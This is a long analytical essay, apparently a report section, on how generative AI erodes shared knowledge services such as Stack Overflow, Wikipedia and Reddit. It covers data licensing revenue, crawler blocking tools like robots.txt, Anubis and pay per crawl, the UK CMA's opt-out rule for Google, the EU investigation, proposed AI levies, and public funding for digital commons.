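Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate the elasticity of effort, or how strongly effort responds to the reward for learning, and there seems to be no published estimate for people who learn with AI. It cannot be estimated from Stack Overflow's figures alone. If the 25% fall in posts after ChatGPT's release reflected an equal fall in effort, the reward for learning could have fallen by 7% with an elasticity of 4, or by 25% with an elasticity of 1. Some people may also have learned just as much but stopped sharing what they learned.

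A researcher would have to change the reward by a known amount, for example by paying randomly chosen people more for correct decisions and measuring how much longer they studied. The upvote experiment on Stack Overflow came close because it rewarded some users at random, but nobody knows whether one upvote raises the reward for taking part by 1% or by 50%.

The elasticity probably also varies between fields. Doctors, unlike people fixing a home computer, have to complete years of training and answer for their mistakes, so they may go on learning even when AI advice is excellent.

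Kallel and El Louadi propose studying companies that give AI assistants to some teams before others. Researchers would compare how much documentation and other public material each team produced, counting both the people who stopped contributing and those who contributed less. The comparison would show how public contributions respond to AI, but Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that it would not measure the elasticity in the model. It could also miss knowledge that had moved to private channels and people who used the time they saved to solve harder problems in public.

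During Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT, programmers' knowledge sharing on GitHub did not change significantly. If ChatGPT had been strongly discouraging people from sharing, sharing should have increased during the ban, though four weeks may be too short for habits to change.

Kallel and El Louadi also suggest checking whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped sharing knowledge. That would test their own simplified version of the model and the one by Baumann and colleagues, but not the main equations of Acemoglu and colleagues, in which AI advice stays just as accurate but people lose the general knowledge they need to use it.

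That model also depends on how quickly general knowledge goes out of date, which researchers could estimate by testing how many old forum answers still work. It depends too on how much each person's learning adds to what everyone knows, which is harder to estimate because much of that learning spreads through conversation and example.

Baumann and colleagues lack an estimate of *m*, the amount by which wider use makes AI worse. Experiments show how training on AI-written text affects small models, and *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) uses evidence of this kind to set the values in its own economic model. That model predicts that AI will displace workers at first and that some of the displacement will reverse as training data get worse. But the experiments fix the amount of AI text in advance, so they do not show how much of it ends up in training data when more people use AI.

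Comparing AI's quality over time would not give *m* either, because developers have improved their models in many other ways while use has grown. A better approach would be to compare many subjects or languages in which people took up AI at different speeds, and check whether successive models improved less where more people had stopped writing. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate.

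## Charging AI companies and limiting their crawlers

Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and Reddit have responded to AI by selling companies access to what their contributors wrote. This is called data licensing, and it can provide a reliable feed of a site's content or permission to use it. What each service can sell depends on the rights its contributors gave it. Many sites also try to keep out crawlers whose owners have not paid.

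### Wikipedia charges for a feed of free text

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles, even for profit, if they credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. The Wikimedia Foundation therefore cannot charge for permission to copy them. Instead, it charges heavy users for fast, reliable access through Wikimedia Enterprise, a service it launched in 2021. Companies can request single articles, download whole editions or receive edits as volunteers make them.

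Wikimedia Enterprise also formats tables and references so programs can read them easily, and supplies scores that estimate how reliable an article's references are. According to TechYes, the Foundation's Lane Becker described the feed as "tuned" for AI companies, and staff consider those companies' feature requests. Smaller users can get a free version.

Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its partners. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but they may still be paying, since customers may stay anonymous.

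In the year to June 2025, Wikimedia Enterprise had revenue of $8.3 million, up from $3.4 million the year before. It had 13 commercial customers, including some on trial or paying in kind. After costs of $4.4 million, it made a profit of $3.9 million, or about 2% of the Foundation's total revenue. That profit equals about 350,000 average donations of $11, so it could make up for a small fall in donations but not a large one.

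The Foundation limits income from Wikimedia Enterprise to 30% of its revenue to avoid depending on a few large companies. The current share is only 4%, and The Signpost reports record total revenue for the year.

The contracts also give companies a reason to stop crawling Wikipedia's public pages. Wikimedia Enterprise reports that this has reduced the load on the Foundation's servers but gives no figure. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales still wants AI companies to "pay their fair share" for the millions of requests they send, according to Digital Journal's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says* (2026).

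### Where Stack Overflow's money comes from

Stack Overflow, which Prosus owns, earned about $115 million in the financial year that ended in March 2025, according to The Citizen's *How AI decimated this Prosus company*. Yet people asked about 70% fewer questions on its forum in 2024 than in 2022.

The company still lost $22 million that year, down from $84 million two years earlier. Sherwood News credits part of the improvement to layoffs and other cuts. Prosus has written off 68% of what it paid for the business.

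Sherwood News also reports that Stack Overflow's revenue has roughly doubled since ChatGPT's release, which is probably an overstatement. TechCabal's *Stack Overflow grew revenue by 33%, according to Naspers’ financial results* (2022) gives revenue of $45 million for the latest reporting period of Naspers, the parent of Prosus. That period was six months, so Stack Overflow was already earning about $90 million a year. The rise to $115 million is about 28%.

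Most of Stack Overflow's money comes from a product that does not depend on a busy public forum. Stack Internal, formerly Stack Overflow for Teams, lets a company run a private question-and-answer site for its staff, and now includes an AI tool that draws on the public archive. In 2022 the product had 1,262 paying teams and brought in $50 million a year, more than half of Stack Overflow's revenue. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, says 25,000 companies now use it, though some may not pay.

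Stack Overflow also licenses its data to AI companies and announced deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024. Users publish their posts under a licence much like Wikipedia's, so the AI companies pay largely for convenient, up-to-date access. There seems to be no published figure for what they pay. The accounts therefore show that Stack Overflow can survive with few new questions, but not whether AI licences have replaced its old advertising income.

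### Reddit can sell more, and earns more

Reddit's users own their posts but allow the company to license them to others, so Reddit can sell both access to the posts and permission to use them. CJR reports that Google agreed in February 2024 to pay $60 million a year, and that OpenAI's later deal is worth an estimated $70 million a year.

The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* values Reddit's content deals at $203 million in total when the company went public in 2024. In its prospectus, Reddit said those contracts ran for two to three years and forecast at least $66.4 million from them in 2024. Some accounts overstate Reddit's licensing income for that year. Sherwood News, for example, reports that it was more than $200 million.

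Reddit's non-advertising revenue, which includes data licensing, has grown since then, from $39 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $48 million in the third. Quartz (2026) attributes the entire first-quarter figure to licensing. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, puts total third-quarter revenue at $895 million, so even the company with the best-known AI licences gets about 95% of its money from advertising.

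| Service | Period | Total revenue | Revenue from selling data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia Foundation | Year to June 2025 | About $208 million | $8.3 million (4%) |
| Stack Overflow | Year to March 2025 | $115 million | Not published |
| Reddit | July to September 2026 | $895 million | At most $48 million (5%) |

### Whether contributors see any of the money

Reddit and Stack Overflow do not seem to share licence fees with the people who wrote the posts. Reddit holds more than 27 billion posts and comments (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). If it earned $48 million from licences every quarter and divided all of it equally among them, each post or comment would earn its writer about 0.7 cents a year. A site could pay more for useful posts, but it would then have to decide which posts were useful and stop people from flooding it with AI text to collect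 the money.

Wikipedia's volunteers do not get paid either, though the Foundation uses its income to run the servers and software they use. An opinion article in The Signpost proposes spending 25% of the Foundation's budget on grants and other support for the community, which would require about $20.8 million more a year. The entire profit from Wikimedia Enterprise would cover less than a fifth of that.

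The Signpost (2026) reported in June that the Foundation had disbanded Community Tech, a team that built tools volunteers had asked for. Higher income from AI companies does not guarantee more support for contributors.

### Deleted answers on Stack Overflow

Some Stack Overflow users were angry when the company announced its deal with OpenAI in May 2024, and several tried to delete their answers. They had written the answers for other programmers and did not want to help train a commercial product, especially one that might not credit them.

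The site does not let users delete an answer that the asker has accepted, so one contributor replaced the text of his most popular answers with a protest message. Moderators restored the originals within an hour and suspended his account for seven days. Under the site's rules, removing useful answers counts as harming other readers. The licence on posts is irrevocable, so contributors cannot withdraw them.

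The protesters could still refuse to write anything new. But nobody seems to have measured how many did, and the number of new questions was already falling so fast that a boycott would be hard to see in the totals.

### Photographers who uploaded less

Better evidence comes from Unsplash, a website where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free. In summer 2020, Unsplash released a set of 25,000 images that companies could use to develop AI. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, Peukert and colleagues (2024) compared contributors whose pictures were in the set with those whose pictures were not.

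People with pictures in the set left the site at a higher rate than usual and uploaded new pictures much more slowly. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and people with more of their work in the set reacted more strongly than those with less. The variety and novelty of contributions also changed, which the researchers warn could eventually degrade AI trained on the site.

Unsplash did not choose the pictures at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the people most affected reacted more strongly, which makes a coincidence less likely. The release also came two years before AI image generators became popular, so competition from AI pictures cannot explain the initial reaction.

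The study suggests that a data deal can itself reduce contributions, even if no user has switched to AI. A service could therefore gain licence fees but lose some of the new material that makes its licence worth buying. But Unsplash gave the pictures away, so the study cannot show whether photographers would have kept contributing for a share of a fee. Peukert and colleagues propose payments that adjust over time to encourage new work.

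### Asking crawlers to stay away

The oldest way to control crawlers is a text file called robots.txt. A compliant crawler reads this file before downloading a site's pages. The file lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site that each should avoid. For example, a library could exclude OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, but admit Google's search crawler.

In June 2024, Reddit changed its robots.txt file to two lines that told every crawler to avoid the whole site. Willison (2024) noticed that Google seemed to receive a different version. Other search engines could no longer show new Reddit pages. According to TechYes, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said Reddit was blocking companies that would not agree to its terms, and named Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity.

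Many other sites have added restrictions. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) studied the sources of C4, a public collection of web text for training AI. Within a year, robots.txt rules had put off limits about 5% of C4's text and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

But robots.txt is only a request. TollBit, which sells a payment system for crawlers, found that the share of AI crawler requests ignoring it rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits if sites think the file does not work, but libraries have described the same problem. In December 2025, US judge Sidney Stein compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign when he dismissed one of the publisher Ziff Davis's claims against OpenAI.

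### Testing for human visitors

Sites that want to do more than ask crawlers to stay away can test each visitor. Some show a puzzle that is easier for people than for programs, though AI has become good at solving these. Others make the visitor's browser do a small calculation. The programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis, a free tool of this kind, in January 2025 after crawlers overloaded Iaso's server.

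Anubis sends the browser a piece of text. The browser adds a number to it and runs the result through a formula that produces a random-looking string. It keeps trying new numbers until the string starts with, for example, four zeros. Each character has 16 possible values, so this takes an average of 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts.

A person might not notice a puzzle that takes their browser a second to solve, but a crawler that had to spend a second on each of a million pages would need more than 11 days of computer time. However, a browser that solves the puzzle receives a pass for later pages, which a crawler can also save. The puzzle also blocks people whose browsers cannot run the calculation, as well as harmless programs such as those that archive web pages.

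### Charging for each page

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, began testing a system called "pay per crawl" in July 2025. It works as follows:

1. A crawler requests a page and proves who owns it with a digital signature.
2. Cloudflare refuses with the code 402, which means "payment required", and gives the site's price.
3. The crawler leaves or repeats the request with an agreement to pay. It can also state the most it will pay in its first request.
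4. Cloudflare delivers the page, charges the crawler's owner and passes the money to the site.

A site sets one price for all its pages and can admit chosen crawlers for free, so a library could charge AI companies and exempt an archive. The system works only if Cloudflare can recognise crawlers that do not identify themselves, since their owners could otherwise take the pages without paying. There seems to be no published total of what crawler owners have paid.

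In September 2025, a group of publishers and technology companies introduced Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which lets websites set terms for how AI companies use their pages. A site's robots.txt links to a machine-readable file that can allow ordinary search but not AI training, or set a price for each crawl or each AI answer that uses a page. Reddit, Quora and Medium were early supporters. More than 1,500 organisations backed the first full version that December, but no major AI company had agreed to pay under RSL when it launched.

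Creative Commons, the non-profit that wrote the licences used by Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, proposed a less commercial approach in June 2025. With CC Signals, the holder of a collection could ask AI developers to do one or more of the following:

- give credit
- support the collection with money or other help
- contribute to the wider community that produced it
- keep their AI system open

CC Signals are requests, which Creative Commons hopes will become a social norm. They suit services that want AI companies to use their material and give something back, but a company that ignores robots.txt can ignore CC Signals just as easily.

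### Small services and Google's crawler

Reddit could negotiate because AI companies wanted its huge, constantly updated collection and because it could afford lawyers. It has sued Anthropic over scraping. A small archive usually has no unique training data to offer and no credible way to threaten a lawsuit.

Charging per page would earn such an archive very little. One collection in the GLAM-E Lab's survey had monthly surges that would add up to roughly 114,000 extra visits a year. If crawlers made all of those visits and paid a tenth of a cent for each, the collection would earn $114 a year. A higher price might drive the crawlers away, which would at least reduce the load on its servers.

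The companies behind RSL also set up a collective to negotiate for many sites at once, as music royalty societies do for songwriters. That could give small sites more bargaining power, but the collective has to persuade AI companies to buy licenses. Like Wikimedia Enterprise, it would also have difficulty selling access to openly licensed text, because companies can lawfully copy that text from someone else.

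Even large sites have little bargaining power with Google. Blocking its crawler usually removes a site from ordinary search results as well as AI answers, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit weighs cutting off Google's AI access* (2026). Google lets sites opt out of having their pages used to train its Gemini models, but doing so does not remove them from AI Overviews. Some regulators want Google to offer a separate opt-out.

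### Researchers and archives lose access too

Measures aimed at AI companies have repeatedly affected others. In 2023, Reddit began charging for large amounts of automated access, partly so that AI companies would no longer get its data for free. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, calculated that the charges would come to about $20 million a year and shut the app down. More than 8,000 Reddit communities closed temporarily in protest. Academics also lost access to Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts that many studies had relied on.

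In August 2025, Reddit stopped the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages because AI companies had been copying Reddit posts from the archive. People looking for a deleted discussion may therefore find no copy.

Stack Overflow used to post regular copies of all its public questions and answers on the Internet Archive. The company paused this in June 2023 and resumed after contributors objected. Since July 2024, people have had to log in to Stack Overflow and agree not to train a language model on the files before they can download them. Volunteers had valued the copies because they would let someone else rebuild the site if the company closed it.

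In late 2025, Creative Commons cautiously supported charging crawlers, but warned that fees could also shut out researchers, teachers and cultural institutions. Exemptions would help, although a small university team might struggle to prove to thousands of separate sites that it qualifies.

### Licence fees do not bring readers back

Reddit's experience suggests that payments from AI companies do not protect a site from losing visitors to them. In late 2025, more than a year after the Google and OpenAI deals, Huffman said AI search was "not a traffic driver today", according to AdExchanger. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *Reddit CEO Pushes Back Against AI-Powered Search Results* quoted him as still looking for a "win-win".

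Rijo reports that Reddit's visits from search engines had fallen "meaningfully" by the third quarter of 2026. Reddit warned that its 130 million daily users could drop by a low-double-digit percentage in the next quarter if the trend continued. Zhang and colleagues found that comments on Reddit rose after Google expanded AI Overviews in 2024, so either that benefit has faded or other changes in search now outweigh it.

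Reddit has tried to negotiate for contributors as well as money. In September 2025, it proposed a new kind of agreement with Google that would encourage Google users to become active contributors to Reddit, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025). By July 2026, Reddit was considering whether to end Google's access to its content for AI.

In October 2026, Reddit announced that it would gradually ask most visitors to log in, partly because most unauthorised scraping takes pages that anyone can open. It will start with tests outside the US. People who follow a link from a search engine will still be able to read the linked page, and Reddit will keep licensing its content.

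Reddit can tolerate losing some casual readers because its app and logged-in users bring in over 80% of its income from users. A similar policy would be much riskier for Wikipedia, which relies on some casual readers becoming donors and editors.

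## Competition rules, public funding and guarantees of human help

Until June 2026, a website that wanted to stay out of Google's AI answers usually also had to give up its place in ordinary search results. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has since ordered Google to let sites opt out of AI answers separately from search. The European Commission is investigating whether Google broke EU law by tying the two together. Governments could also raise money for shared services or guarantee human help to users who depend on it. Some such measures are in force, but those that would make AI companies pay are still proposals.

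### The UK's rule on AI answers

The CMA acted under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. This law lets it set rules for a company with "strategic market status", meaning lasting power over an important digital market, without first proving that the company broke competition law. The CMA gave Google this status in general search in October 2025. On 3 June 2026, it imposed the rule explained in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

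Google must let publishers withhold their pages from AI training and from "grounding", in which an AI system looks up web pages to write or check an answer. The opt-out covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and products outside search, such as the Gemini chatbot. Google may not rank a site lower in ordinary results for opting out. It must also credit its sources clearly, and show publishers how often their pages appeared in AI answers and how often people clicked through to them.

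Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, and has three more months to let sites withhold single pages, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026) reports that Google began testing an opt-out switch with some UK sites on the day of the decision and plans to offer it worldwide. The test also gave sites figures on how often their pages appeared in AI answers. A month before the deadline, Google had nothing to announce about adding more data, according to Southern's *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (2026).

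Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that a site could block one and allow the other. The CMA judged this about as effective as the switch but less proportionate. Some publishers also wanted separate choices for training and grounding. Google objected that sites could then stay in AI answers for the traffic while refusing to help train the models behind them. The CMA did not require separate choices, partly because too many options could confuse publishers.

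### What non-profit sites gain from it

The CMA counts anyone who puts content on the web as a publisher, so the rule covers Wikipedia, library websites and university repositories as well as newspapers. But a site that opts out alone may not get its readers back. Google can still write an AI Overview from other sites' pages, and people will still see it first. Agarwal and Sen found that people click on outside websites less when they see an overview. The site that opted out also loses its links in the overview.

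Websites might therefore all gain by leaving together, even though each has a reason to stay. Some respondents to the CMA's consultation similarly warned that AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers may feel unable to opt out.

Openly licensed sites have even less control. The CMA bars Google from paying someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but still allows it to use open-source datasets, which may contain the same pages. Many of these datasets include Wikipedia's articles, which other websites can also lawfully republish.

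Wikipedia may benefit more from the required statistics. Google disputes the use of search referrals to measure Wikipedia's losses. Figures on AI answers would help settle how many readers still reach Wikipedia through those answers, but Google may report AI Overviews and AI Mode as one total. Clearer credit would reduce reuse without acknowledgement but do little to reduce competition for people's time.

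The rule does not require Google to pay publishers. The CMA expects publishers to negotiate better deals once they can refuse, and has promised further measures if publishers need them. A small archive is unlikely to hold anything Google would pay to keep. Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen told the CMA that a right to refuse had already disappointed publishers in the EU, where a copyright directive lets them charge for their content but Google has the stronger bargaining position. They wanted mandatory licensing. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) criticised the draft rules more broadly for not addressing the causes of Google's market power.

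The CMA's rule can reduce the harm only where services lose readers to Google's results page. It does not apply to ChatGPT or to the AI tools in code editors, so it would not bring questions back to Stack Overflow.

### The European Commission's investigation

The Commission opened its case in December 2025 under Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025) describes two suspicions. Google may have used publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly, and may have given them no way to refuse without losing access to search. It may also have trained its models on YouTube videos under unfair terms while barring rival developers from using the videos for training.

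Unlike the CMA, the Commission must prove an abuse before it can impose a penalty. It could then fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue and order the company to change its conduct or structure, according to PPC Land's *European Commission opens probe into Google's AI content practices*.

The case was still open in late 2026. In July the Commission asked publishers whether they would use Google's new opt-out, and their answers could decide the outcome, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). On 29 October, three months after Google launched AI Overviews in France, five French publishing groups announced a further complaint. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that their statement gives no traffic figures, so it adds nothing yet to the public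 evidence of losses.

A French press association had earlier asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). That request may make no progress while the EU case is open, because the Commission's proceedings bar national authorities from pursuing the same practices.

If the Commission orders Google to offer a better opt-out, non-profit sites would probably get it too. Requiring Google to pay would help them less, at least where their licence already lets anyone reuse their text. A fine would go into the EU budget, not to websites. The case addresses only the visits and income lost to Google.

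### A levy on AI companies

Competition rules leave each site to bargain for itself. A levy would collect money from AI companies by law and share it out, so a service could receive income even after its visitors had left.

In Open Future's *Beyond AI and copyright*, Paul Keller proposes a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. The money would go to creators and other rights-holders, and to public broadcasters, libraries and museums, open platforms such as Wikipedia, and publicly funded AI. Even a low rate could raise a lot compared with what these services spend. If the companies covered earned $20 billion a year from AI, a 1% levy would raise $200 million, nearly as much as the Wikimedia Foundation's annual budget.

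The main difficulty is deciding what to tax, as Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* suggests. A chatbot subscription is clearly AI revenue, but it is less clear how to count revenue from an advert that a search engine shows beside both an AI answer and ordinary links. A bank may also use AI without selling it. Vincent would rather tax private gains from shared resources than AI as such, partly because critics fear that an AI tax would reduce growth and investment. That avoids defining AI, but it would require estimating how much of a company's profit came from Wikipedia or open-source code.

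*Mining the commons* argues for a narrower "commons levy" on heavy AI use of resources such as Wikipedia. It also warns that a service funded by a few AI companies may come under the influence of those that can threaten to withdraw. Companies cannot opt out of a tax as they can end voluntary contracts like those Wikimedia Enterprise sells, but the danger would remain if the service's income depended on how much those companies used its pages.

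Not every proposed AI tax would help shared services. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would make certain AI companies transfer half their ownership to the US government, but the proceeds would fund payments to Americans, according to The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*.

### Compulsory payment for training

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, has proposed a levy tied more closely to copyright. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that AI developers would pay into a fund for creative work and, in return, be protected from legal claims for training on material that anyone can open online. In effect, they would pay the levy instead of getting permission to train on that material. They would still negotiate licences for other uses.

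Payments from AI companies might not reach most of the people who build shared resources. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* points out that the organisations that distribute copyright payments serve professional rights-holders. A novelist may already belong to one, but someone who answered 500 questions on Stack Overflow almost certainly does not. A fund that used only those organisations could move money from AI companies to publishers and leave Stack Overflow with nothing. Keller's proposal avoids this by paying institutions as well as individual creators.

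Both kinds of levy address lost income, but they don't bring back the people who used to ask questions, fix errors or answer newcomers. Stack Overflow's revenue has grown since 2022, yet people have not returned to its forum in their former numbers.

### Public money for digital commons

Germany already pays for some open-source maintenance from its federal budget. The agency now called the Sovereign Tech Agency has funded work on widely used software since 2022, and curl was among its early projects. In July 2025, OpenForum Europe and two research institutes proposed a European version in a study that GitHub commissioned. They asked for at least €350 million from the EU's next seven-year budget, or about €50 million a year, to pay maintainers for repairs, security work and upkeep.

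Such grants address the problem in Koren and colleagues' model, where maintainers lose their reward because users stop visiting. A grant pays them whether or not anyone reads the documentation. It could also pay people to check the large number of security reports, but it doesn't help a forum whose members have stopped writing.

The main objection is that taxpayers would subsidise companies that use the software for free, including AI companies. Businesses might also contribute less once a government paid. Organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source worldwide, so a cut of less than 1% in their support could offset the proposed €50 million. Funders can reduce that risk by paying for work that no company has a reason to do, such as repairing a library that thousands of programs use but nobody sells.

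Wikipedia would also have reason to be cautious about government funding. A government that pays for an encyclopaedia may want to influence its articles, and a later government that dislikes them may withdraw the money.

### Rights to reach a person

Funding an organisation does not guarantee that a person there will be available to help, so some laws protect people who need help by letting them ask for a human. An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, which member states have had to apply since 19 June 2026, lets customers dealing with a chatbot or similar tool ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

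The directive helps when a company replaces its staff with AI, which leaves users who depend on those staff without help even if no other customer chose to leave. But it covers banks and insurers, and a similar right could not sensibly bind volunteers, since nobody can order a programmer to answer strangers on a forum.

A legislature could give clients of publicly funded services a similar right. For example, it could require legal aid offices to keep a phone line when they move first interviews online. But a right to speak to someone would help little without enough staff, and legal aid phone lines already have long queues.

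### Duties to keep offline access

Cash in the UK is a close parallel to a shared service that most people have stopped using. As customers moved to cards, cash machines and bank branches became less profitable, but some people still depended on them. Since September 2024, Financial Conduct Authority rules have required the largest banks and building societies to assess local needs before closing such services and to fill significant gaps, at their own expense. The test is whether people can still get cash, so falling customer numbers alone do not show that a branch's cash services are no longer needed.

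Libraries in England have had legal protection for much longer. The Public Libraries and Museums Act 1964 requires councils to provide a "comprehensive and efficient" service. But the Act does not define those words, and councils have closed hundreds of libraries since 2010. A more specific duty, like the one on banks, could require a council that wants to close a library to first show where local people without a computer would go instead.

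These duties address the closure of a service after other users have left, but they do not protect its quality. For example, a library can stay open with shorter hours and no one who has time to help with a benefits form.

### Funding by need instead of visits

Funders can also stop basing a service's funding on visits. Congress requires the Legal Services Corporation to divide its main grants according to how many poor people live in each area. An area with 2% of the country's poor receives about 2% of the money, however many of them apply for help. If AI halved the number of applicants there, the local legal aid office would keep its share and could spend more time on each remaining case.

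The formula protects an office's share of the funding but not the total, which Congress still sets each year. It also doesn't measure whether an office is doing good work. Waiting times, unanswered calls and the staff hours that cases need would be more informative than population or visits. A library where people had mostly stopped bringing quick questions could use these figures to show why it still needed most of its staff.

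### The case against intervening

People often have good reasons to leave a shared service. Stack Overflow closed or ignored many newcomers' questions, and tutoring centres shut before most students start their homework. Public funding that kept such services unchanged would have rewarded them for failing people. Hirschman saw the same danger in the state's support for the Nigerian railway.

Money spent keeping a nearly empty reference desk open could instead pay for home internet access or another housing lawyer. AI companies may pass a levy on to their users, some of whom had no tutor or lawyer before. A rule that made AI advice worse, like the accuracy cap in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, could harm those people much more than a levy would.

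This objection is strongest when the remaining users could switch without losing anything. It is weaker for people who cannot read a chatbot's answer or who need a lawyer in court, because they need help just as much after others have found a better option. Even so, helping them in a new way may be cheaper than preserving the old service. For instance, a librarian could visit a community centre two days a week instead of the library keeping a building open.

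Governments can limit the risk by reviewing what they fund. The CMA must by law keep checking whether its rule on Google works, and can change or revoke it. A grant for a library or advice office could require similar reviews, and reviewers could ask the people who still use the service what they would do without it.
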